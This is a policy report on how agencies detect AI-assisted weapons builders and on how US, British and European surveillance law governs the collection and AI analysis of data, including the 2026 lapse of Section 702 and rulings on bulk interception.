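Intelligence agencies often cannot use the information they collect as evidence in court. A defendant has a right to challenge the evidence, which may mean learning who the informant was or how an agency read a message. Once that is public, the informant may be in danger and other plotters will stop using the same channel. A foreign agency may also have shared its tip on condition that nobody uses it in a trial.

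In the United States, the Classified Information Procedures Act of 1980 lets a judge in a criminal case replace secret documents with a summary if the defendant can still mount a fair defence. If no summary would be fair, the government may have to choose between revealing the secret and losing the charge. Britain generally keeps phone calls and messages intercepted there out of criminal trials.

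The usual solution is to treat the intelligence as a lead and collect new evidence that prosecutors can show in court. German authorities did this in the Cologne ricin case. The German broadcaster DW reported that the foreign tip was not conclusive enough to act on, and that a call from a member of the public helped confirm it. Police surveillance and a search then supplied evidence for a trial, and a court sentenced Sief Allah H. to 10 years in prison for making a biological weapon and preparing an act of violence, according to DW's *10 years for IS ricin attack plan* (2020).

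### Arresting early or waiting

Gathering evidence this way takes time, and the Cologne investigators had little. Sief Allah H. began buying materials in mid-May 2018 and had made ricin by June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tunisian man allegedly made ricin for German attack, prosecutor says* (2018). The Combating Terrorism Center at the US military academy recounts that security agencies discussed him at a joint meeting on 1 June and again on 11 June, when they had more detail about the ricin. Police arrested him the next day. Waiting gave them a strong case, but by then he had already made the poison.

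German authorities moved faster in January 2023, when American officials warned them that two Iranian brothers in Castrop-Rauxel might be planning an attack with cyanide or ricin. NDTV cites a German magazine report that American agents had infiltrated a Telegram chat in which the suspects asked about bombs and toxins. Police arrested both men within days of the tip becoming serious enough to act on, but searches of two garages found no usable evidence. Prosecutors dropped the case against the older brother, Newsday reports. A court still sentenced the younger to four years, and Germany's highest criminal court upheld the conviction.

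British police had a similar dilemma in August 2006, when they were watching a group that planned to blow up transatlantic airliners with liquid explosives. Pakistan arrested a suspected organiser before the British were ready, so the police had to detain the others at once. The first jury could not agree on whether airliners were the target, and prosecutors needed a second trial to convict three men of the airliner plot.

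Investigators who act in haste can also arrest the wrong person. In 2013 the FBI arrested a Mississippi man over ricin letters sent to President Obama and others. *Man in ricin case* (Amy and Pettus, 2013) reports that prosecutors dropped the charges after searches of his homes found no ricin, while investigators searched another man's house.

How long police can safely wait before intervening depends on what the weapon could do. They can watch someone who has a few castor beans for longer than someone who may be growing a contagious virus, because one mistake with the virus could kill people far beyond the original target. For the most dangerous agents, police would probably have to intervene early and accept that some suspects will go free.

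All this assumes the warning arrives in time. Russell Vane of Virginia made ricin at home around the end of 2022 and kept it in a test tube, according to FFXnow (2024). The FBI searched his house in April 2024, about 15 months later. The authorities had noticed him because a news site reported that his militia had cut ties with him over his talk of homemade explosives, according to WTVR (2024).

### Programmes in other countries

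Police can arrest a weapons builder abroad only if the local government allows it or makes the arrest itself. In a friendly country, a shared tip may be enough. The local police in northern Yemen probably won't arrest the rocket builders there, because the Houthis control the police.

Diplomacy needs the least certainty, since a government can ask questions before it is sure of the answers. But asking warns the other side, and inspectors generally need permission to enter. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention can demand an inspection of a suspect site at short notice, yet none did so in the treaty's first 25 years. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention can complain to the UN Security Council. Russia did so in 2022, making accusations about laboratories in Ukraine, but the Council rejected its proposal for an investigation.

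Sanctions can make a programme more expensive and can be lifted if the finding proves wrong. Other countries have to enforce them, and any permanent member of the Security Council can veto UN sanctions. North Korea has carried out at least five nuclear tests since the UN first sanctioned its programme in 2006.

Stopping a cargo requires more specific information, including which ship and container it is in. In 1993 the United States insisted that a Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was carrying chemical weapons ingredients to Iran. Inspectors searched it in Saudi Arabia and found none. In 2002 Spanish forces boarded a ship and found North Korean Scud missiles, but the United States let the missiles go on to Yemen because no law forbade the sale. To board a ship on the high seas, a navy normally needs the consent of the country where the ship is registered. The seizure that exposed Libya's dealings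 with the Khan network worked partly because the shipowner cooperated.

Sabotage does not require consent, but the saboteur has to know the target in detail, including which machines matter. The Stuxnet computer worm, which researchers attribute to the United States and Israel, destroyed about 1,000 Iranian centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran replaced them. The owner of a small laboratory may be able to replace any destroyed equipment within a week.

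Military force needs the most confidence because its damage can't be undone. In 1998 American missiles destroyed a medicine factory in Sudan. US officials said a soil sample showed that the factory was making a nerve agent ingredient, but nobody confirmed this independently. The invasion of Iraq in 2003 was a far more damaging error. Israel's 2007 bombing of a building in Syria was better supported, since UN inspectors later judged that the building had very likely been a nuclear reactor.

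Even an accurate strike can make the next warning harder to get. After Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who then could not verify where its enriched uranium was. Allison and Herzog (2025) warn in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* that a state that fears exposure may stop hiding its programme and race to build a bomb. They add that final assembly can take place in small, scattered laboratories. A government is therefore more likely to succeed by acting against an enrichment plant or reactor than by waiting until the weapon is being assembled.

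### What survives an arrest

Police cannot take back an open model, even after they destroy a poison and lock up the person who made it. If the group trained its own version on specialist material, a copy of that version may survive on a drive that nobody finds. Swiss investigators faced a similar problem when they found electronic bomb designs on the computers of Khan network members and could not know who else had them.

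People also keep the skills they have learned, so a builder who has spent a year getting a process to work could start again after prison or teach somebody else. Arresting several members does lasting damage if the work depends on a team's shared know-how, as Ouagrham-Gormley believes, but it delays the programme less if one person with a good AI model can do the work.

An arrest still removes someone who wanted to cause harm, and such people are much rarer than capable models. It may also lead investigators to suppliers and accomplices. But an agency that stops one group should expect the next group to start with AI at least as good as the last group's.

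### How much time AI could take away

An agency's time to act runs from the first trace it could notice until the weapon is ready. AI shortens this period if good advice means the builder needs fewer attempts after buying the first supplies, but not if it only speeds up reading and planning at home, because an agency could not see those stages anyway.

Suppose a builder needs 12 weeks from the first suspicious purchase to a usable weapon. The authorities take three weeks to notice the purchase, four to check it and two to obtain a warrant and prepare a raid, so they arrive three weeks before the weapon is usable. If AI cuts the builder's work to eight weeks, the authorities arrive a week too late. These numbers are invented, but they show how saving the builder a moderate amount of time can make the authorities too late.

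There is little measured evidence of how much time AI saves. Bengio and colleagues report that AI helps novices find and interpret relevant information faster than internet searches do, but that finding covers research, not building a weapon. In Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial, AI users saved six days on a single task. Neither result shows how many weeks AI would take off a complete weapons programme.

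Allison and Herzog model the detection of secret nuclear weapons programmes mathematically. Their model scores the technology available to builders and to detectors, and detection becomes less likely as the builders catch up. The basic version assumes that some state secretly tries to build a bomb once every 20 years on average. If R is the expected number of undetected attempts in a decade, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−R).

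With slow AI progress, R is 0.17 and the chance is 16%. If the builders' technology at first doubles every seven months, R rises to 0.40 and the chance to 33%. The chance reaches 76% if more states also try because detection is weak. An early, expensive improvement in detection removes nearly all the risk in the slow case, but in the fast case without those extra states it only reduces R from 0.40 to 0.39.

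Allison and Herzog present the model as a way to compare policies, not as a forecast. The seven-month figure comes from general AI progress, and nobody has shown that nuclear engineering speeds up at the same rate. An enrichment plant takes years to build even with excellent advice, so AI probably shortens warning time more for biological weapons and drones than for nuclear weapons.

Agencies can use AI to work faster too, mainly by noticing purchases sooner and checking records more quickly. It will not help much with practical delays like those that held up the Aum raid. Governments can address those delays before any warning arrives by training and equipping raid teams, arranging laboratory tests in advance and deciding who takes charge. They could also record how many days each step takes in real cases, to identify where a faster weapons builder is most likely to get ahead of them.

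## What United States law lets agencies collect and search

An agency can act on a warning only if someone is allowed to see the purchase, message or journey behind it. In the United States, the rules depend mainly on whose information it is and where that person lives. Agencies can spy on foreigners abroad with little outside approval, but they normally need a judge's permission to read an American's messages or search an American's home. They can also buy a lot of information about anyone without asking a judge.

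American law already allows most of what an agency needs to investigate a known suspect, but it does not let agencies read everyone's messages to look for unknown ones. AI could make that limit less effective, because agencies can use it to infer things about people from data they lawfully hold for other reasons.

### The Fourth Amendment and Carpenter

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution bars unreasonable searches. Police normally need a warrant based on probable cause to enter a home, search a laptop or listen to a call. In an emergency, such as when they reasonably believe somebody is about to release a poison, they can search without a warrant and justify it to a court later.

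The Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the government needs a warrant even to wiretap a domestic group that it considers a threat to national security. The Court did not decide what a president may do about foreign powers, and much of the later law on spying deals with that question. In 1990 the Court held that the Fourth Amendment did not protect a foreigner's property in another country.

Since the 1970s, courts have also held that people lose most of this protection for records they share with a business. An FBI agent can get a chemical supplier's sales records with a subpoena, a legal demand that does not require probable cause, or the supplier can hand them over voluntarily. A builder leaves purchase records even when the AI runs offline, so these are among the easiest records for investigators to get once they know whose to ask for.

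In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the Supreme Court made an exception for location data. Investigators had obtained about four months of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had used. The Court held that even seven days of such records reveal so much that the government needs a warrant to make a phone company hand them over. In *Chatrie v. United States* (June 2026), it extended this reasoning to shorter periods. Just Security's *AI and the Commercial Data Loophole* explains that even a brief record can show a visit to a psychiatrist, an abortion clinic or a political rally.

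In *Carpenter* (2018), the Supreme Court reasoned that many dull records can together describe a person's life. AI can assemble a similar picture from shopping, travel and web records, so defence lawyers have a reason to ask for the same protection for those records. But the Court called its decision narrow and said it was not questioning ordinary business records, so agencies can still easily obtain a supplier's invoices.

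### Individual orders under FISA

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA) of 1978 created a secret court to supervise spying inside the United States. Under Title I of the Act, officials who want to intercept someone's communications must apply to this court with the Attorney General's approval, and the judge hears only the government's side. Officials must identify or describe the target, swear to the facts that make them suspicious, and say what they hope to learn and how long the surveillance would last.

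The judge must find probable cause that the target is a foreign power or an agent of one. Foreign powers include governments and international terrorist groups, and in 2008 Congress added foreign organisations that spread weapons of mass destruction across borders. An American counts as an agent only if they knowingly work for or help such a power. Title I therefore does not cover an American who builds a weapon alone because of a private grievance.

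In an emergency, the Attorney General can approve surveillance before applying to the court, but must apply within seven days. The Congressional Research Service describes an exception that lets the president, acting through the Attorney General, authorise up to a year of surveillance without a court order. This exception covers only channels used exclusively by foreign powers, so it would not help much against a small group.

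AI changes less here than elsewhere. Software can help draft an application and read intercepted messages, but it cannot make someone an agent of a foreign power. Offline models could make these orders harder to get. Najibullah Zazi's email to an al-Qaeda courier revealed his foreign connection, which a question to a downloaded model would not have done. Using a Chinese company's model would not make someone an agent of China.

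### Section 702

Congress added Section 702 to FISA in 2008 so that agencies would not need a separate order for every foreign target. To get foreign intelligence, they may target any foreigner they reasonably believe to be abroad, even if they do not suspect that person of a crime. American email, phone and cloud companies must hand over the target's communications.

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence submit a certification to the FISA court, with rules for choosing targets, protecting information about Americans and searching what the agencies collect. The court can approve the certification for up to a year. It reviews the rules but does not choose or approve the roughly 350,000 individual targets.

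When a target writes to an American, the agencies collect that message too. An FBI officer who follows the rules can later search the collected messages for an American's name, phone number or email address without a warrant. These searches, which officials call queries, are the most disputed part of the law.

Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance*, whose author works at the Brennan Center, describes two ways AI could increase the number of Americans affected. Software could help the NSA choose many more foreign targets, and every new target brings in the messages of more Americans. Models can also interpret slang and indirect references that older search tools missed. That would be useful against plotters who avoid naming what they are making, but models could interpret the messages of everyone else in the database just as well.

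AI also makes it less clear what a query is. The rules on searching for Americans apply when an analyst uses a term that identifies one, and agencies record each such term. A language model can search by meaning instead. An analyst might ask which of a target's correspondents seem to be collecting laboratory equipment, and the model could identify an American whose name nobody had typed.

Such a search might not appear in the published count of queries about Americans, and a new warrant rule based on search terms might not cover it either. Congress could avoid this by requiring a warrant before anyone opens an American's messages, however the software found them.

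### How Section 702 lapsed

Congress gave Section 702 an expiry date and repeatedly postponed it in the first half of 2026 in the hope of reaching an agreement, according to *The 702 Ultimatum* (Guariglia, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. A bipartisan deal then fell apart. Seven Senate Republicans voted to block debate on it, according to *FISA spy tool to lapse June 12 unless deal can get done* (Bullis, 2026). Sledge reports that Democratic support for the law collapsed because President Trump had chosen Bill Pulte, a mortgage official and political ally, to lead the Office of the Director of National Intelligence temporarily.

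The repeal took effect automatically on 12 June 2026. It removed Section 702 and the rest of Title VII of FISA, including sections that had required court orders for deliberately targeting Americans abroad.

Collection under Section 702 has continued. Lawmakers and congressional aides say the FISA court approved a one-year certification in March 2026, and the law keeps any existing certification in force until it expires. The court's order is secret. The Brennan Center calculates that the certification runs until 17 March 2027, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026).

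Companies still have to hand over data while the certification lasts. The transition rules preserve both their duties and their protection from lawsuits, although some commentators thought companies might refuse because the law behind the demands had expired. The court can hold a company in contempt if it disobeys. In 2008, after an earlier surveillance law had expired, the same court considered similar wording and decided that it could still enforce demands made under that law.

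The lapse has therefore made little practical difference so far. If Congress does nothing, the larger change will come when the certification expires. Agencies would then generally have to apply for an individual order for each target whose messages they want from an American company. Preparing hundreds of thousands of applications would be impractical, and many of the targets would not qualify. For example, a foreign equipment dealer who has sold parts to a weapons programme may know a great deal about it without being its agent.

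In June the Republican chairs of the Senate's intelligence and judiciary committees asked the administration to list the targets it might lose and to find other ways to watch them. They also suggested drafting an executive order to fill the gap if necessary.

### The failed attempt to use the defence bill

After the November elections, supporters of Section 702 tried to renew it before Democrats took control of Congress in January. Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican, proposed attaching it to the annual defence bill, which Congress nearly always passes. Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House intelligence committee, also wanted to act quickly because he expected the next Congress to pass "a very different 702" (Baratta, 2026, *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*).

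Opponents wanted to wait for the same reason. The campaign group Demand Progress and 26 other organisations wrote to congressional leaders on 12 November asking them to keep the renewal out of the bill. Demand Progress argues in *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026) that the next Congress would be more likely to add privacy protections. Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat who has sought a warrant requirement for years, told Sledge that he had never felt so close to real reform.

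On 8 December the House and Senate introduced different versions of the defence bill after failing to agree on a compromise. The next day it was still unclear how they would reconcile the two, according to Political Wire's *GOP in Disarray as Defense Bill Deal Unravels* (2026). The bill had therefore not renewed Section 702 by 9 December, and Congress had a little over three months before the reported certification runs out.

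### Whether the FBI should need a warrant

In arguing to renew Section 702, the government says that more than 60% of the items in the president's daily intelligence briefing rely on information collected under it. In November the Director of National Intelligence, the Attorney General and the CIA director warned Congress that delaying renewal would endanger Americans at home and troops abroad.

Speed is the most important issue in the argument about warrants. At the start of an investigation, the FBI may have only a phone number from a foreign partner and not know whether its owner is a plotter, a victim or someone uninvolved. Searching messages the government already holds can help the FBI find out within minutes. Investigators could not show probable cause at that stage, which is why Christopher Wray, then the FBI's director, told Congress in 2023 that a warrant requirement would in effect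 ban such searches.

Critics point out that the FBI has searched databases containing these messages for information about Americans millions of times, and that the FISA court found its violations of the rules "persistent and widespread". FBI staff had looked up political donors and people arrested at protests. Critics also object in principle to letting the government collect and then read Americans' private messages without a warrant.

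In 2024 Congress wrote the FBI's stricter internal approval procedures into law. The FBI's searches for Americans had already begun to fall. They dropped from 119,383 in 2022 to 5,518 in 2024, then rose to 7,413 in 2025. Agencies can cite these figures as evidence that internal controls work. Critics can reply that 7,413 searches come to about 20 a day, few enough for judges to review, and that a future FBI director could be less careful.

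Congress could renew Section 702 unchanged, as H.R. 8035 proposes, or it could require a warrant for searches about Americans and narrow the range of companies that must hand over data, as S. 3893 proposes. A House bill from April 2026, printed in congress.wiki's *Record* (2026), would instead require a government attorney to approve FBI searches for Americans. An attorney could stop careless searches, but would still work for the government. A vote on a warrant requirement could be close, since the House rejected one in April 2024 on a tie of 212 to 212.

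The 2024 proposal allowed searches without a warrant in an emergency or with the person's consent. A foreign tip that an American would release a pathogen within days would probably count as an emergency. The harder case is an American who has written twice to a foreign dealer in laboratory equipment, with no sign of an imminent attack and too little evidence for a warrant. The FBI would have to start with sales records or an interview, which could take weeks or alert the suspect.

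The FBI could estimate how many useful searches a warrant requirement would have blocked by reviewing those from the past few years and counting how many would have met neither the probable-cause test nor the emergency test. Judges or inspectors with security clearances could check the count. If nearly all the searches would have met at least one of the tests, the agencies' case against warrants would be much weaker.

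A warrant requirement would protect only Americans and permanent residents. Agencies could still search the same database for information about a foreigner abroad without a judge's approval.

### Collection abroad under Executive Order 12333

Executive Order 12333, which President Ronald Reagan issued in 1981, still governs most American spying that FISA does not cover, much of it outside the United States. Agencies may collect information about foreign governments, organisations and individuals under procedures that the Attorney General approves. No court authorises or reviews this collection.

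Unlike Section 702, the order lets agencies collect in bulk, without first choosing a target. Under a programme codenamed SOMALGET, the NSA recorded almost every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days. The CIA has run bulk programmes that collected some Americans' financial records. Agencies publish no comparable figures for the two authorities, but Just Security considers it almost certain that they collect far more under the order than under Section 702.

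Agencies are not supposed to use this power to target Americans, but they inevitably collect some Americans' information. They normally have to delete it after five years unless someone has found a reason to keep it. They replace Americans' names with labels such as "USP1" in the reports they circulate, and an analyst who wants a name has to ask for it and give a reason. The FBI has no specific rules for searching this material for information about Americans, only a general requirement to have a valid purpose.

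AI can search far more of this bulk material than people can, so using it here is the closest an agency could come to searching a foreign population for unknown weapons builders. Because such plots are rare, most of the people flagged would still be innocent, as in the earlier calculation, and they would be foreigners whom American courts do not protect.

AI could also weaken the rules on deleting messages and masking names. A senior official can extend the five-year limit for material with intelligence value. A model could write plausible justifications for keeping millions of messages, far more than the official could properly consider. A model could also work out from context who "USP1" is, without anyone formally requesting the name.

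Just Security describes these as risks and documents no cases of them happening. The studies it cites on identifying people used LinkedIn profiles and research interviews, and people may be easier to identify from those than from intelligence reports. However, Anthropic's tests of linking social media accounts, described earlier, suggest that current models could do some of this work.

Under the order, agencies can also break into a foreigner's computer abroad without a judge's approval. An AI model run privately offline may save its conversations on the computer, where an agency could find them if it already knew whose computer to look for and could reach it.

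### Buying data from companies

An agency generally needs no warrant, court order or subpoena to buy information. Apps, advertisers and websites collect people's locations, browsing and purchases, and data brokers resell the data. Government lawyers argue that *Carpenter* limits only what the government can force a company to hand over. The Supreme Court has not ruled on government purchases of such data.

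US military agencies have bought location and internet traffic data on a large scale. In 2020 the news site Motherboard reported that US Special Operations Command had bought access to location data from several apps, including a Muslim prayer app with more than 98 million downloads. The Defense Intelligence Agency has received phone location data that included devices in the United States. Several branches of the military reportedly bought access to a database of global internet traffic that grows by more than 100 billion records a day.

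Each agency largely approves its own purchases of commercial data. A 2024 policy calls for intelligence agencies to protect "sensitive" commercial data more carefully, such as data that contains a substantial amount of information identifying Americans. But the agencies decide what counts as substantial and which safeguards to use. In June 2026 the Trump administration replaced President Biden's rules on AI in national security with less detailed ones. The new rules require agencies to respect privacy and civil liberties but do not specify how, although the administration promised a further framework for September.

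Older software linked purchased records that shared a detail such as a name or phone number. Language models can also identify someone from the content and style of their writing, and can process unsorted material. An agency could use them to connect an anonymous forum post about toxins with a person who regularly visits a rented workshop, or just as easily to list people who are likely to attend a protest.

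In 2024 the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have stopped federal agencies from buying certain data that they would otherwise need a warrant to get. The Senate did not take it up, and a broader bill with similar limits is still pending. The Pentagon, which does not count these purchases as surveillance, says the law already bans mass surveillance of Americans. This position was part of the background to its dispute with Anthropic.

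### When a model learns from secret records

These rules mostly assume that an agency holds separate records, which people can find, share and delete. Feldman argues in *The Collection Fallacy* (*Journal of National Security Law & Policy*, 2026) that AI models do not store information this way. Training adjusts a model's weights to reflect patterns in millions of documents, and afterwards the model usually contains no separate copy of any one document for an official to find or remove.

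The Office of the Director of National Intelligence first applied the existing rules to AI models in November 2024. Under its interim guidance, an agency that buys a commercial model does not "collect" the data the developer trained it on, as long as the agency cannot access that data in its original form. Feldman thinks this is sensible, but he has an objection concerning agencies that fine-tune a model on their own files. One contractor, for example, fine-tuned Meta's open Llama model on military doctrine and intelligence guides.

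If those files contain protected information about Americans, the agency must follow its rules on keeping, sharing and searching the information. Feldman uses the Defense Department's rules to show why this is difficult:

- **Keeping:** If the agency has to delete one document, it may have to discard or retrain the whole model, because nobody can reliably remove one document's influence from the weights.
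- **Sharing:** Everyone who uses the model might need permission to see all the files used to train it, even if the model never reveals them. Officials are also supposed to share no more than necessary, but they cannot hand over a smaller part of a model.
- **Searching:** The guidance can treat each question to the model as a search of its training files. Analysts would have to justify the question as though they were looking up a record, although the model generates an answer from patterns.

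Feldman expects cautious government lawyers to avoid these problems by discouraging agencies from training their own models. Agencies would then buy closed commercial models that they cannot fully inspect. They could also connect a model to a separate database, from which it retrieves documents without any change to its weights. The ordinary rules work better in that case because the documents remain separate, although Feldman thinks the results may be worse than those of a model trained for the job.

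He proposes exempting a model if its builders can show, through tests, filters on answers and training methods that limit memorisation, that the model does not reveal protected information. In the longer term, he wants the rules to distinguish storing a document from learning from it, and to focus on what users can see. The 2024 guidance was due for review every six months, but the government has not published a revision.

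Feldman and Just Security agree that the current rules fit AI badly. Feldman, who is mainly concerned with models that learn from protected files, thinks the rules obstruct useful models. Just Security argues that they fail to protect people when a model reads those files and draws conclusions about people in them. Both can be right, because they are considering different uses.

Feldman's proposed tests would deal better with memorised records than with inferences. A model that never repeats a line from a file might still infer, from a few purchases and messages, that a particular American is ill, gay or planning a crime. Some of these inferences will be wrong, and a filter for names and addresses may not stop them. An exemption would need to cover what a model can infer about identifiable people as well as what it has memorised.

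The rules that Feldman criticises probably do limited harm to the search for weapons programmes. An agency that wanted to train a model on old procurement cases would have few to use, and general models already contain a good deal of information about chemistry and front companies. Connecting a general model to a database of suspicious orders would provide much of the benefit of training and let analysts check the original record.

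### Two suspects with the same model

Suppose two people download the same open model and use it only on their own computers. One is a foreigner living abroad, and the other is an American living in the United States with no foreign contacts. Each orders a fermenter from the same American supplier, which finds the orders odd and reports both buyers to the FBI.

| Source of information | Foreigner abroad | American at home |
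|---|---|---|
| The supplier's records | Available from the supplier | Available from the supplier |
| Purchased data | No warrant | No warrant |
| Messages held by American companies | Section 702, with no individual order | A criminal warrant |
| Messages collected abroad | Executive Order 12333, with no judge | Only if collected while spying on someone else |
| The computer running the model | Executive Order 12333, with no judge | A criminal warrant, except in an emergency |

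The NSA could begin reading the foreigner's email soon after the report if it reasonably expected to learn something about weapons of mass destruction. It could also try to break into the computer. If Section 702 is not renewed, then after March 2027 the agencies would lose their easiest way to get his messages from American companies, but they would keep their powers abroad.

The difficulties in the foreigner's case are practical. He may not use any American services, and his computer may be hard to reach. The FBI cannot send a subpoena to a shop in his town, and the local police may not want to help. If the supplier had been foreign too, American agencies might never have heard about the order.

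The American is easier to reach in person, but the law protects him much more. No court could approve FISA surveillance, because nothing connects him to a foreign power. The case belongs mainly to the FBI, whose guidelines let agents make basic inquiries without evidence of a crime. They could check public records, interview him and watch him in public. With a subpoena, they could learn what else he had bought. They could not normally read his email or search his laptop without probable cause, and buying one fermenter would not establish it.

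Offline AI makes that standard harder to meet, because no AI company or human adviser knows what he asked. The best evidence of his intentions may be on his laptop, which agents need a warrant to search.

The law therefore leaves a larger gap in detection in the American's case. Congress could narrow it by letting agents search the computer of anyone whose order looked suspicious, although the courts would probably strike such a law down. The searches would also intrude on too many innocent people. In the earlier example of a supplier with 50,000 customers, agents who relied on a single test would search roughly a hundred innocent people's computers for each plotter they found. A visit or a phone call would intrude on those people much less, and might produce enough evidence for a warrant.

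Purchased data is the largest gap in privacy protection. An agency could have bought both men's location histories before either ordered anything, along with those of millions of uninvolved people. Searches of such data are also the most likely to produce an unmanageable list of innocent people. Congress could require a warrant for Americans' purchased location data. This would probably do little to hinder the detection of weapons programmes, because investigators with good evidence against a suspect could still obtain that person's records.

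## What British and European law requires

European governments have to show that an intrusion on privacy is necessary and proportionate, whereas in the United States an agency's powers depend mainly on whose information it wants. An intrusion is necessary if the agency needs the information for a legitimate purpose such as national security. It is proportionate if the expected benefit justifies the harm to privacy and no less intrusive method would work. An agency can lawfully collect records on millions of innocent people if the collection meets both tests and the law contains enough safeguards against abuse.

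The tests come from Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects private life and correspondence. Britain and 45 other countries have signed the Convention, and the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg interprets it. In 2023 the court held that Article 8 also protects people abroad whose messages British agencies intercept in Britain. The European Union has a separate court in Luxembourg, whose new rulings no longer bind Britain.

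### Bulk warrants in Britain

The *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* governs most electronic surveillance by MI5, MI6 and GCHQ, Britain's domestic, foreign and signals intelligence agencies. They can apply for bulk warrants to intercept messages, obtain phone and internet companies' records of who contacted whom, or hack many devices at once. Bulk interception and bulk hacking must mainly target people outside the United Kingdom, the Channel Islands and the Isle of Man, and national security must be one of the reasons for any bulk warrant.

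A senior minister decides whether the warrant is necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a serving or former senior judge, must then approve the decision. The commissioner reviews only whether the minister could lawfully and reasonably have reached that conclusion. The warrant lists the purposes for which analysts may search the material. They need a further warrant to pick out and read the messages of someone known to be in Britain.

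A British agency needs a judge's approval before it collects foreign messages in bulk, whereas the NSA can do so under Executive Order 12333 without such approval.

### Bulk personal datasets

The Act has separate rules for bulk personal datasets, which are collections of records about many people, most of whom are unlikely ever to interest the agencies. A laboratory supplier's customer list would count as one.

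| Dataset | Who approves its use | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary dataset that the agency keeps | Minister and judge | Passport records |
| Dataset with low or no expectation of privacy | Head of the agency, and usually a judge | A public telephone directory |
| Dataset that another organisation holds and the agency searches there | Minister and judge | Another department's immigration records |

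Parliament added the rules for low-privacy data and for other organisations' data in the *Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024*. Under the low-privacy rules, the agency's head considers what the data contains, whether people published it themselves or agreed to its publication, whether an editor checked it, and how widely others already know or use it. The head must also believe the use is necessary and proportionate, but a judge reviews only whether the data meets the low-privacy test. Once a judge approves a category of datasets, the agency can add more datasets to it without asking again.

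The government's code of practice, *Bulk personal datasets* (2025), allows officials to consider how they will use data when deciding whether lighter rules apply to it. Data that would normally be too private for those rules may qualify if an agency uses it only to build and test machine-learning models. Officials may also consider that personal data is routinely available on public forums in some countries, free or for a price.

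In its response to the Home Office's consultation on the codes, Privacy International argued that the idea of "low privacy" data conflicts with long-standing privacy law and leaves out safeguards that the Convention requires. The objection is weak for a telephone directory but much stronger for leaked or resold personal details, because the people concerned never agreed to the leak or resale.

### What the Strasbourg court required

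In 2013 the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden revealed that GCHQ was intercepting traffic from undersea cables. Campaign groups and journalists challenged this in *Big Brother Watch and Others v. the United Kingdom*, on which the European Court of Human Rights gave its final judgment in May 2021. The judges accepted that bulk interception can be vital for finding unknown threats, and left each country to decide whether it needs such a system. But they required "end-to-end safeguards". The agency must assess at every stage whether its measures are necessary and proportionate, an independent body must approve the operation at the start, and independent overseers must supervise and review it.

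The court described four stages. The agency intercepts and briefly stores messages, software applies search terms to them, analysts examine what the software picks out, and the agency keeps, uses or shares the results. The court reasoned that each stage intrudes further on privacy than the one before, so the safeguards should become stronger with each stage.

The court found three faults in the British law of the time, which dated from 2000. Ministers approved warrants without any independent check, the warrants did not specify the types of search term that analysts would use, and analysts did not need prior internal approval for terms linked to an identifiable person, such as an email address. The 2016 Act dealt with the first fault by requiring a judge to approve warrants as well. The court did not rule on whether the 2016 Act as a whole is good enough.

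AI makes the court's four stages harder to apply. Older software could check messages for a phone number or address and discard most of them, but a language model could interpret everyone's messages before an analyst opened any. Janjeva, Calder and Oswald (2023) studied how automated analysis intrudes on privacy in British national security and police work. According to Computer Weekly, Marion Oswald has since argued that collecting data without consent is always intrusive, even if nobody sees it. The magazine also reports a survey in which only one person in ten supported national security agencies' use of predictive tools.

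A defender of automated searches could reply that discarding an innocent message unread does its author little harm. This argument is fairly persuasive if the agency deletes everything the model rejects, but less so if it keeps the model's scores or summaries.

### What the EU court allows

The EU Court of Justice has been stricter about making phone and internet companies store records of everyone's contacts and movements. In *La Quadrature du Net* (2020), it ruled that governments may not require this as a routine precaution, even to fight serious crime. They may require it for national security if they face a genuine and serious threat that is present or foreseeable. The order must last no longer than strictly necessary, although a government can renew it. Binding review by a court or independent body must also be available. On the same day, in a case brought by Privacy International,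 the court held that Britain, which still had to follow EU law, could not make companies pass everyone's records to its agencies.

A government needs solid grounds for believing there is a threat, so the existence of capable open models would probably not justify such an order. Evidence that a group was trying to obtain a dangerous pathogen might justify one. In practice, the exception can last a long time. France issued a one-year order in October 2021 and has renewed it since.

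The 2020 ruling also covers software that searches these records for suspicious patterns. A government may use such software only during such a threat, and the search criteria must be specific, reliable and non-discriminatory. A person must re-examine every match before the authorities act against anyone.

The court said more about AI in a 2022 case on airline passenger records. It noted that at least five in six of the passengers flagged by automated searches in 2018 and 2019 were false matches when officials checked them. It barred self-learning systems that can change their own criteria without human review, and warned that opaque AI might make it impossible to know why a program had flagged someone. An agency could stop a model from changing by fixing its weights, but it would be harder to explain a flag well enough for the person to challenge it.

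These EU rulings apply when a government makes companies store, analyse or hand over data. If an agency taps a cable itself, national law and the Convention apply instead.

| Stage | Britain's 2016 Act, bulk warrants | Strasbourg court, bulk interception | EU court, communications data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Minister and judge approve a warrant | Independent body approves the purpose and scope | Serious threat, time limit and binding review |
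| Choosing what to search for | Search must fit a purpose listed in the warrant | Warrant covers types of search term, and someone approves terms linked to a person | Criteria must be specific, reliable and free of discrimination |
| Examining results | Extra warrant to read messages of people in Britain | Analysts must justify what they examine | A person checks each automated match |
| Afterwards | Limits on copying, sharing and keeping material | Rules on storage, sharing and deletion, with independent review | Authorities tell people they have singled out, once it is safe to do so |

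### How British agencies use AI, and the exemptions

Privacy International examined British practice in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published on 3 November 2026. It concludes that agencies probably use AI to summarise and translate documents, judge people's sentiments, map their relationships, predict their movements and identify targets. It expects agencies to collect more data because AI makes it more useful, and to move from investigating known threats towards predicting unknown ones.

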